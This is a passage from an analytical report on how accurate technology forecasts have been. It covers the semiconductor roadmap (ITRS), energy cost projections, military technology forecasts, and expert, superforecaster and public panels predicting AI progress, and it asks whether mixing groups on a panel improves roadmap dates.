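The prediction relied on a rule that the engineer Robert Dennard and colleagues published in 1974. If engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage by the same factor $k$, it switches faster, and its power use and area both fall by a factor of $k^2$. A given area of chip therefore produces no more heat than before. The rule broke down because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are off, so manufacturers could not keep lowering the voltage, and faster chips became too hot.

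Experts knew about the leakage, which both Dennard's paper and the 2001 ITRS mention. Yet the 2005 edition still projected that clock speeds would grow by about 17% a year until 2022. The contributors cut this rate to 8% in 2007 and to roughly 4% by 2011. Over ten years, clock speeds would grow nearly fivefold at 17% a year, but only by about half at 4%.

The contributors had warned readers not to treat every target as certain, and engineers had overcome many earlier obstacles that looked just as serious, so it would be a little unfair to call the contributors careless. But they could not judge whether anyone would find a way around this obstacle. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* attributes the optimism to people assuming solutions long before anyone had developed and tested them. Its second example is a 2004 roadmap for quantum computing, which forecast machines with 50 qubits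 (the basic units of a quantum computer) by 2012 and was also much too optimistic.

This is a good example of a shared bias. Experts from five regions and several kinds of organisation made the same mistake in edition after edition, so adding more experts would hardly have helped.

### Why the ITRS ended

In the 1990s, the National Academies' *International Technology Roadmaps* put any major physical limit at least 15 to 20 years away. By 2013, the ITRS contributors expected flat chips to reach fundamental limits within their 15-year horizon. The price of a new factory had also doubled about every four years, reaching $14 billion in 2015, so only the largest companies could keep up.

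Customers had changed too. Phone makers wanted chips that used little power and fit many functions into a small space, including radios and motion sensors, which don't necessarily improve as they shrink. The 2005 edition had already added a second direction of progress for such functions, called "More than Moore" after Moore's law, the trend towards more transistors on each chip. A roadmap built around a single shrinking measurement was becoming less useful for planning.

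In 2014 the committee announced that it would reorganise the 17 subjects into seven broader ones. The ITRS ended the following year, and its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), published its first full report in 2017. The IRDS also looks 15 years ahead, but it covers whole systems and their applications as well as components. Its first report put the red brick wall for memory cells four years away, compared with 12 years in the 2001 ITRS. Later editions deal more with changes in the shape of devices. EDACafe (2020) reported that the contributors expected manufacturers to start moving to a new transistor structure after 2022 and eventually to stack transistors in layers.

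### Did the roadmap predict progress or cause it?

Reflexivity is the effect of a published forecast on the event it predicts, and the ITRS is probably the best-known case in technology. A chip factory needs printing machines, chemicals, wafers and test equipment from different companies, all suited to the same generation of chips. A supplier has nobody to sell to if it is ready years before the others, and loses its customers if it is late.

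Suppose three suppliers could each be ready in 2004 if they invested heavily now, or in 2007 if they did not. The investment pays only if all three make it. If the roadmap's date is 2004 and everybody believes it, each supplier does best by investing, and the new chips arrive that year. If the date is 2007, each does best by waiting, and the chips arrive then. Either forecast would be right, so its accuracy would be very weak evidence of the contributors' foresight.

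Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling the law named after him "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep to the curve. The 2013 ITRS partly accepts the same description of the roadmap and adds that companies used its targets to compare themselves with one another. Kerr and Phaal quote Bob Galvin, who ran Motorola, saying that roadmaps "attract resources from business and government" and had muted officials' questions about funding basic technology.

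Self-fulfilment is only part of the explanation, though. If suppliers had just aimed at the published dates, every new generation would have arrived on time. The first two in the table did, but the next four came two to four years early. Companies seem to have treated the dates as the slowest acceptable pace and tried to beat their rivals. Published targets also could not overcome physical limits, as clock speed showed. The 2013 edition calls a new printing method, extreme-ultraviolet lithography, "the official hope of the industry" and then reports that it was late, partly because nobody had a powerful enough light source.

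A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. The 1999 edition of the semiconductor roadmap warned of a "red brick wall" that might stop progress by 2005, and the 2001 edition moved the date up to 2003. Manufacturers still moved to smaller features in 2004 and 2006. Someone scoring the roadmap would have to count the warning as a false alarm, even though it may have led researchers to work on the right problems in time.

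Nobody can say how much of the progress the roadmap caused. Irei finds cause and effect difficult to demonstrate because the contributors only set targets, and a much larger number of researchers elsewhere did the work. Moore's law had also held for about 25 years before the first roadmap, and simple extrapolation could have produced most of the 1994 dates. Starting at 350 nanometres in 1995 and multiplying by 0.7 every three years gives 245, 172, 120, 84 and 59. The official figures were 250, 180, 130, 100 and 70. The experts' main contribution was the detail behind the dates, which each supplier could use to learn what the others would need.

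The ITRS also does not show whether a broad panel forecasts better than a narrow one, because no second panel forecast the same targets. The group became broader in 1998, when four more regions joined, but the technology changed so much afterwards that comparing forecasts from before and after would mean little.

### Would the same thing work for AI?

Supporters of roadmaps can reasonably reply that, for planning, a date that comes true because everyone worked towards it is as useful as one that somebody foresaw. A supplier that opened a factory in 2004 would have benefited from having customers ready, whatever the reason. This argument is convincing for the industry as a whole, but less so for each member. Irei points out that many firms could not afford the pace, and that Japan's market share fell almost continuously for 30 years although its companies had the same roadmap as everyone else.

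Whether AI could repeat the success depends on the conditions that made it possible:

| Condition | Chips | AI |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed measure with a steady trend | Feature size and bits per chip | Yes for computing power, but not for what systems can do |
| A theory of what each step requires | Dennard's rule, until it broke down | Partly: more computing power and data improve test scores fairly regularly, but this does not show which new abilities will appear |
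| Contributors who control the result | Chip makers and their suppliers | Largely for chips and data centres, but not for services that need permits, insurance or public support |
| A shared interest in meeting the date | Strong | Weak where a service threatens jobs or where people want slower progress |
| Willingness to publish | Detailed technical tables, open to anyone | Limited, since developers keep much of their internal data secret |

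A roadmap for AI chips and data centres could therefore work rather like the ITRS. A roadmap for driverless buses would have much more difficulty. A developer that believes the roadmap's date of 2032 may invest to be ready by then, but a city council loses little by waiting until 2035 to see how the buses work in other cities. An early date could even delay the service if it alarmed the drivers' union into organising against it sooner.

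Sarma and colleagues say shared AI timelines can help people coordinate safety research, infrastructure and regulation. They also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated, and that optimistic or pessimistic stories can reinforce themselves. For example, an investor might take a developer's forecast as evidence of fast progress and invest more, and another forecaster might then count that investment as further evidence.

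### Expert judgement against simple trends in energy

Energy researchers have compared expert forecasts with simple trends, which the chip industry used implicitly. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) studied six energy technologies for which they had both expert forecasts and actual costs. They also generated forecasts from two kinds of trend alone, as if made in various past years, and checked both sets of forecasts against 2019 costs.

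One kind of model extends a version of Moore's law, in which the cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. The other uses Wright's law, in which it falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. With a fall of 20% per doubling, the cost after $n$ doublings is

$$C_n = C_0 \times 0.8^n$$

The models' ranges were more likely than the experts' to include the actual cost in 2019, and the models' middle estimates were closer to it. For costs in 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, which seems unwise given the experts' record.

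However, every method underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think this is probably because government policies, along with social and market forces, changed the whole energy sector. Suppose, for example, that a solar panel costs $100, production has been doubling every three years, and the cost has been falling by 20% per doubling, or about 7% a year. Moore's law and Wright's law would then both predict a cost of about $51 in nine years. If subsidies make production double every 18 months instead, the cost will fall to $26 after six doublings, which someone using Wright's law would get right only by predicting the subsidies.

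*Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) shows how large such errors can be. Way and colleagues gathered 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, all from large models of energy and the economy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but the cost actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projected rate gives a fall of 23%, and the actual rate gives a fall of 80%. A complicated model can therefore still be too pessimistic if the people who build it assume slow progress. Way and colleagues made their own forecasts from trends that they had first tested on historical data, and concluded that a rapid move to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars.

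The bias here is the opposite of the one in the British self-driving roadmap. Social pressure may be one cause. The energy researcher Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in ten years, even after solar power had achieved one. People in every sector can feel that pressure, so mixing sectors would not necessarily remove it. *Clean technology cost projections*, a collection of cost data, notes that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic and could slow the change to clean energy by misdirecting investment. That would be another case of reflexivity, in which a pessimistic forecast helps cause slow progress.

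Quartz adds that politics and opposition from established energy companies held back the spread of renewable energy even as costs fell faster than experts expected. Forecasters of AI could make the same two mistakes, expecting capabilities later than they arrive and deployment sooner than it happens.

None of this work compares broad panels with narrow ones. Meng and colleagues compared experts with models, and Way and colleagues compared models with what happened. Nemet's study of energy experts found differences between sectors, but it concerned costs in 2030 and could not show who was right. The energy results are evidence of how well people forecast technology over long periods, and they suggest that any panel, mixed or not, should have to beat a simple trend. In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, Meng's co-author Anadon cautions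 that the study covers one period and technologies whose costs move together. The six technologies therefore don't provide six independent tests.

Experts may still be useful if organisers ask them different questions. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's parts were and how much each had to be customised for its site. They then used data from older technologies to convert the answers into rates of cost reduction. When they tried this on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. For the buses, organisers would ask insurers how many years of claims data they need and compute the start date from the answer, instead of asking insurers for the date.

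### Forecasts 20 to 30 years ahead

Japan's government has run some of the largest Delphi surveys on technology. Roughly every five years since 1971, it has asked thousands of experts from universities, companies and public bodies about hundreds of possible advances, up to 30 years ahead. Officials later reviewed the early surveys and counted roughly two thirds or more of the topics as realised. But that total includes topics that were only partly realised, and those fully realised were a minority. Coming true eventually is also an easier test than coming true in the forecast year. The panels were broad, but no narrower panels answered the same questions, so the effect of that breadth is unknown.

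Kott and Perconti (2018) were more explicit about their scoring in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 statements about the technology of 2020 from five sources published in the 1990s or in 2000, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. One statement was that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army worked independently, and at least four of them judged each statement. They could give any score from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), and Kott and Perconti settled the disagreements.

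The success rate depends on the rule:

| What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|
| More than half true | 59 of 81, or 73% |
| Average of all scores, with partial credit | 76% |
| At least half true | 66 of 81, or 81% |
| A promising direction that researchers are still pursuing | 72 of 81, or 89% |

Under the last rule, a forecast counts as a success even if nobody has built the technology it predicted. That may be good enough for a research manager deciding what to fund, but it is no use to an army that planned to have the weapon by 2020.

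Some of Kott and Perconti's other choices favored the forecasters. A statement could count as true if one working system had passed its tests in any developed country, even if no army had adopted it. They also left out forecasts that were too vague to judge, and did not count important technologies that all five sources had missed. But they made the test harder by removing caveats such as "if research makes enough progress" and by publishing their results two years before the forecasts fell due.

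Statements about information technology, such as sensors and communications, scored 87% on average, compared with 65% for physical things such as weapons and vehicles. Kott and Perconti cite a similar finding by Albright, who checked forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, but fewer than half of those in other fields were. Albright suggested this was because computers had been following steady trends already visible in 1967. If the pattern holds for AI, forecasts about software may be more reliable than those about robots and vehicles.

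A third study they cite, from 2011, looked back at 18 predictions about mental health care made in 1981. Half were that something would happen and half that something would not, and 13 (72%) were right. Guessing by coin toss would get at least 13 right about one time in 20, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

Fye and colleagues (2013), whom Kott and Perconti also cite, reported the lowest success rates. They found that 38% to 39% of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for 11 years or more. Their test was much stricter about timing than Kott and Perconti's. The event had to happen within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the stated year, so an event forecast in 2000 for 2020 had to happen between 2014 and 2026. A weapon forecast for 2020 that was ready in 2010 would fail this test but pass Kott and Perconti's.

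None of these figures is broken down by whether the panel was broad or narrow. Kott and Perconti did not study a panel, and they declined to rank their five sources because a novelist and a defence analyst had such different aims. The gap between 14% and 89% comes partly from different forecasts and partly from different scoring rules, and nobody has scored the same forecasts under both sets of rules.

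## How accurate mixed panels have been about AI

Several panels have collected AI forecasts from more than one kind of contributor, and enough of those forecasts can now be checked to show which way they erred. The panel members answered separate questions and did not link milestones into a roadmap, so their record is evidence about mixing groups but not about whether a dependency graph would improve the dates. Most of the questions with known answers are about capabilities, because anyone can look up a benchmark score the day it is published.

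### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for this tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. They answered 172 questions about threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with some questions resolving within a few years and others by 2100. Hadshar describes a four-stage process in which the organisers encouraged participants to give persuasive reasons as well as accurate forecasts.

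By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, which the organisers analyse in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of these questions were about AI performance on tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result.

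| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best AI score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The same improvements in language models raised all four scores, so the four misses are not independent. Still, the superforecasters had a proven record of accuracy, months to work and an incentive to be right, and they gave one of the decade's best-known AI results a chance of about 1 in 43.

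### Why the two groups tied overall

Across all resolved questions, the experts (counted only on questions in their own field) and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and could easily be due to chance.

A large gap on four questions can have little effect on an average of 38. Treated as yes-or-no questions, the four AI results give the experts an average Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82. If the groups tied on the other 34 questions, the gap over all 38 would be only about 0.02, and the superforecasters could have closed it by scoring 0.03 better on each of those 34. The institute used a different scale, so this only illustrates how a tie could arise.

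The experts also did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, whereas the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

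In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen. Although the two groups tied overall, a roadmap's organisers need to know which group to trust on their particular subject.

The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, which is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. Showing that the mix of groups contributed to this would require comparing that median with the median of an equally large group of experts alone or superforecasters alone.

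Simple rules were hard to beat, as they were for energy costs. Individual forecasters did worse than both a rule that predicted no change and a rule that extended current trends. There was weak evidence that the combined median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule. Many of the questions suited such rules because they concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. The participants did beat a sample of educated members of the public, who did 1.82 standard deviations worse.

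The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts deserve more trust. So far it can't, because participants who did well on the 38 questions gave much the same estimates of the risks by 2100 as those who did badly. The next questions fall due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Experts put the probability at 9% and superforecasters at 1%.

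### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament compared subject experts with generalists. The institute's newer project is better suited to comparing sectors, because its organisers recruited from each one separately. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a panel of 339 experts who have answered regular surveys since June 2025, with monthly surveys planned for at least three years. The experts come from four groups:

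- computer scientists with highly cited or highly rated papers on AI;
- economists, including many who study the effects of AI and other new technology;
- staff of AI companies and contributors to leading models;
- researchers at institutions that shape the debate on AI policy.

Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The organisers give a past value as a starting point where possible, and write down beforehand how they will decide the answer. For most quantities, panelists give a middle estimate and a range. Some of the pay depends on accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Panelists can compare their answers with the group's once the results are out, and from the second year the organisers will repeat earlier questions, so the panel works a little like a very slow Delphi study.

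Recruitment was hardest in industry. Only 57 of the 1,640 industry professionals on the organisers' extended list had completed a survey, compared with 96 of 881 people in policy. Murphy and colleagues reweight the answers so that the panel resembles the people they first set out to recruit. This corrects for traits they can observe, such as seniority, but they can't use it to learn what engineers who know about unreleased models and declined to take part would have said.

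Differences between the four groups of experts, which included economists and people working at AI companies, were small and rarely statistically significant. But individual experts often disagreed. A quarter of them gave more than an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics, while another quarter gave less than 30%. Murphy and colleagues calculate that disagreement between people accounts for 51% of the variation in the forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty for the other 49%.

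This counts against the argument that different sectors' errors will cancel. If computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers lean the same way to about the same extent, combining their forecasts gives roughly the same result as using any one group's. But the panel is only a partial test of the argument, because all four groups follow AI professionally and probably read much of the same work. The organisers did not set out to recruit insurers, unions or city councils.

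Superforecasters' predictions were mostly close to the experts', but they expected slightly less progress. The public differed more from the experts. FrontierMath, for example, is a set of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The median expert expected AI to solve 75% of them by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%.

### How the panel's forecasts have done so far

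AI has already passed most of the experts' FrontierMath forecasts for 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Only 23% of the experts had given a middle estimate of 90% or more for 2030.

Experts also underestimated progress on a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey from November and December 2025, in which the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three between them. The top score therefore rose more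 than AI's abilities did, but the forecast for 2030 was still far too low.

The organisers repeated one of their first questions in April and May 2026. It uses a scale of technological importance devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the level that people expected AI to reach by 2040 changed as follows:

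| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters changed their forecasts the most, and the gap between them and the experts halved. On some questions, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. For example, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete programming tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with 80% success, by 2028. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2037. Superforecasters and experts may have sensibly learned from the same surprises, but a panel that mixes them today has less variety of opinion than one did in 2022.

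On a shorter-term question, all three groups nearly agreed that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person between 3 and 3.5 hours, with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Because the groups' forecasts were so close, weighting them differently could not have produced a forecast much above 3.5 hours.

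Experts in the same survey also forecast when AGI would arrive. The organisers defined AGI as a commercial system that beats nearly all professionals at nearly all economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, with a middle date of 2050 if they do. Because 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that they don't agree before 2100, the date by which AGI is as likely as not is later. The overall chance reaches 50% when the chance within the 80% reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which is at roughly 2057 based on the experts' answers.

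One question about adoption can now be checked. Todd reports that most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and that the actual figure was 5.7%. The organisers had given them a starting point that was also too low, 2% in late 2024. That figure came from a working paper whose authors later gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. Panelists who started from 2% and answered 4% were predicting that the share would double, but if 4.1% is right, and comparable with the later figure, the share grew by only about 40%. The panelists may therefore have underestimated the level of use and overestimated its growth.

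The other adoption forecasts will take longer to check. The median expert expected that in 2030 AI would assist with 18% of US work hours and autonomous vehicles would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips.

### The disputed scenario question

In the first survey, the organisers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. They asked what percentage of panelists would, at that time, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as a 23% chance of that scenario happening.

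The share of people expected to call progress rapid can differ from the probability that it will be rapid. For example, two imaginary panelists might both predict a share of 23% for different reasons. Anna is sure that progress will be moderate but expects people to disagree about it, with 23% calling it rapid. Ben thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everybody calls it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody does, which averages out to 23%.

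After readers raised the problem on a forum in November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute changed the wording. The report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, now say what share of panelists the experts expected to choose each scenario. One of the report's authors had defended the design because a question about other people's votes has an answer, which lets the organisers reward accuracy. That is an advantage for a vague subject such as "the general level of AI progress". In 2026 the organisers kept this advantage for the AGI question but avoided the confusion by asking for the probability that more than half the panelists would agree.

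The critics also objected that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress, such as household robots that can make coffee in some homes, so panelists who expected less had no lower option. The same author replied that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too. The wording does allow that, but the label "slow" may still have influenced what panelists considered normal.

Another dispute over a summary followed in 2026, when Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, published *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The company objected to the institute's account of when superforecasters expected AI to beat them at forecasting, and pointed readers to the full report for the nuance.

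### Surveys of AI researchers alone

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences, which gives a record for a single sector. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. They gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. For all occupations to be fully automatable, they gave a 50% chance by 2116.

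Both dates are forecasts of what will be feasible, 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, so the 69 years between them do not represent the time employers would take to adopt the technology. AI Impacts told people who answered the question about tasks to "think feasibility, not adoption", and whether an occupation is automatable also depends on what machines could do. Since an occupation consists largely of tasks, one would expect the two dates to be fairly similar. Some people dispute this because a job may involve more than the tasks one can list, but 69 years is a very large difference, and much of it probably comes from how people respond to the two phrasings.

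Sarma and colleagues' RAND report gives the same two years, but calling them "medians" is slightly misleading. For the question about tasks, AI Impacts fitted a probability curve to each of 1,714 responses, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. That year may not divide the researchers evenly between earlier and later dates.

The researchers' longer forecasts have begun to look much too late. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the median estimate for when AI would solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. Todd adds that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, apparently including one of the Millennium Prize Problems, so the estimate was about 28 years too late.

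The mixed panel looks better on this point, since its median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. But the panelists answered at least six months later, in a period of rapid progress. Their question was also easier to satisfy, because it counted cases where AI only gave substantial help. So the difference may have little to do with the economists and policy researchers on the panel.

AI researchers' forecasts have not always been too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews the first survey, in which 352 researchers predicted in 2016 when AI would reach 32 milestones. In its broadest summary, the article describes their forecasts for roughly the first six years as "just right".

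### Company leaders, experts, superforecasters and the public

Todd compared the forecasting records of four groups over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were usually slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

The people with the most to gain from early dates came closest in this ranking, the opposite of what a reader of the British self-driving roadmap might expect. One reason for caution is that Todd belongs to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and had argued in public for fast progress, although Todd's own forecasts were also mostly too slow. The result also depends on which of the company leaders' many remarks someone chooses to check. An event that takes 18 months instead of six is only a year late,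 but it took three times as long as forecast, and at that ratio an event forecast for five years ahead could take 15 years. Leaders of the main AI companies have predicted that human-level or superhuman AI will arrive between 2026 and 2029, and those predictions are a much harder test than a forecast for the next product.

Revenue is a rough measure of deployment, because customers pay for systems they expect to use. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself forecast $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year, which may prove too high.

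Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey about benchmark results at the end of 2025. Forecasters looking only a year ahead came fairly close on most of the tests, though the larger misses were again on the low side. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The worst miss was on a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low.

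A small team with a shared view of AI has erred in the other direction, by predicting faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. Two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, a development the scenario places a year away would take about 18 months. Yet even this team underestimated revenue. They predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was in fact earning about $65 billion.

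Adding such people to a panel could improve its forecasts of capability dates, because their forecasts tend to be too early and most others' too late. Suppose a company leader expects a new ability in six months, a superforecaster expects it in 24, and it arrives in 12. Their average forecast of 15 months is three months too late, while the leader's is six months too early and the superforecaster's is 12 months too late.

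### Did capability forecasts err late and deployment forecasts early?

Most of the evidence fits the first half of this pattern. Experts, superforecasters and the public all expected lower benchmark scores than AI achieved. The main exceptions are the 2016 survey, some of the one-year forecasts and *AI 2027*.

There is less evidence on deployment, and it is mixed. The British self-driving dates were mostly too early, at least on a strict reading. So were the tournament's forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture, which are not about AI but also depend on large equipment and willing buyers. But use of AI at work and AI companies' revenue were higher than most forecasters expected. The more useful division may therefore be between software that people can adopt on their own and services that need physical equipment and official approval. This is a guess that fits the few resolved questions,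 and future results could easily overturn it.

Forecasts about the wider economy have been accurate so far, mainly because they predicted little change. Todd notes that most forecasters did not expect large effects on output or employment by now, and that none have appeared. A forecast of no change would have scored just as well.

The effect of mixing groups can be estimated for a few questions by giving two groups equal weight:

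| Question | Experts | Second group | Equal mix | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance given to the 2025 Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% (superforecasters) | 5.5% | It happened |
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | 75% | 50% (public) | 62.5% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Cost of clean hydrogen in 2024, per kilogram | $3.50 | $4.50 (superforecasters) | $4.00 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from air in 2024, million tonnes | 0.60 | 0.32 (superforecasters) | 0.46 | 0.01 |

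The second group expected less progress in every row. Adding its forecasts made the AI forecasts worse and the climate forecasts better, but no mixture of the two groups could have matched the actual outcomes, because both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate. In these cases, averaging did little more than protect readers from relying on the worse group alone.

This suggests combining a roadmap panel's answers differently for different milestones. Adding cautious outsiders to a panel of developers would probably have made its forecasts of benchmark dates less accurate in recent years, but might have improved its forecasts for a driverless bus service. Organisers could give developers more weight on what the bus can do, and insurers, regulators and councils more weight on when it may carry passengers, though nobody has yet tested whether this works.

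The panels now under way could provide part of that test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* covers 69 prominent economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 ordinary Americans, who answered between October 2025 and February 2026. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's question about ride-hailing is the best candidate for testing forecasts of deployment on the road. When the 2030 figures come out, the panel's organisers will be able to check whether computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers all erred in the same direction, or whether some groups overestimated the share and others underestimated it.
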